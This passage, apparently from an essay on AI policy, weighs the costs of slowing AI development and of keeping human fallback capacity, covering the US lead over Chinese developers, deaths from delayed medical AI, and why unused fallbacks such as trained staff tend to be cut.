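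National rules would still leave foreign rivals free to continue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If every American company delayed its work by six weeks and Chinese companies lost no time, the lead would shrink by about a fifth. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers would have less new American work to learn from. Longer delays would be riskier, and the estimate depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American work.

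Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The risk of such deaths is a serious objection to slowing the development of medical AI, but a weak one to most fallbacks, because they leave existing systems in use. The insurer with 20 handlers, for example, would still give 90 percent of its claims to AI.

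Fallbacks are also easy to cut because they look more wasteful each year they go unused. The British Antarctic Survey's ozone measurements seemed wasteful too, until they revealed the ozone hole. A law requiring organisations to keep trained staff would make such cuts harder, but legislators would have to pass it while they still depended on voters who wanted it.
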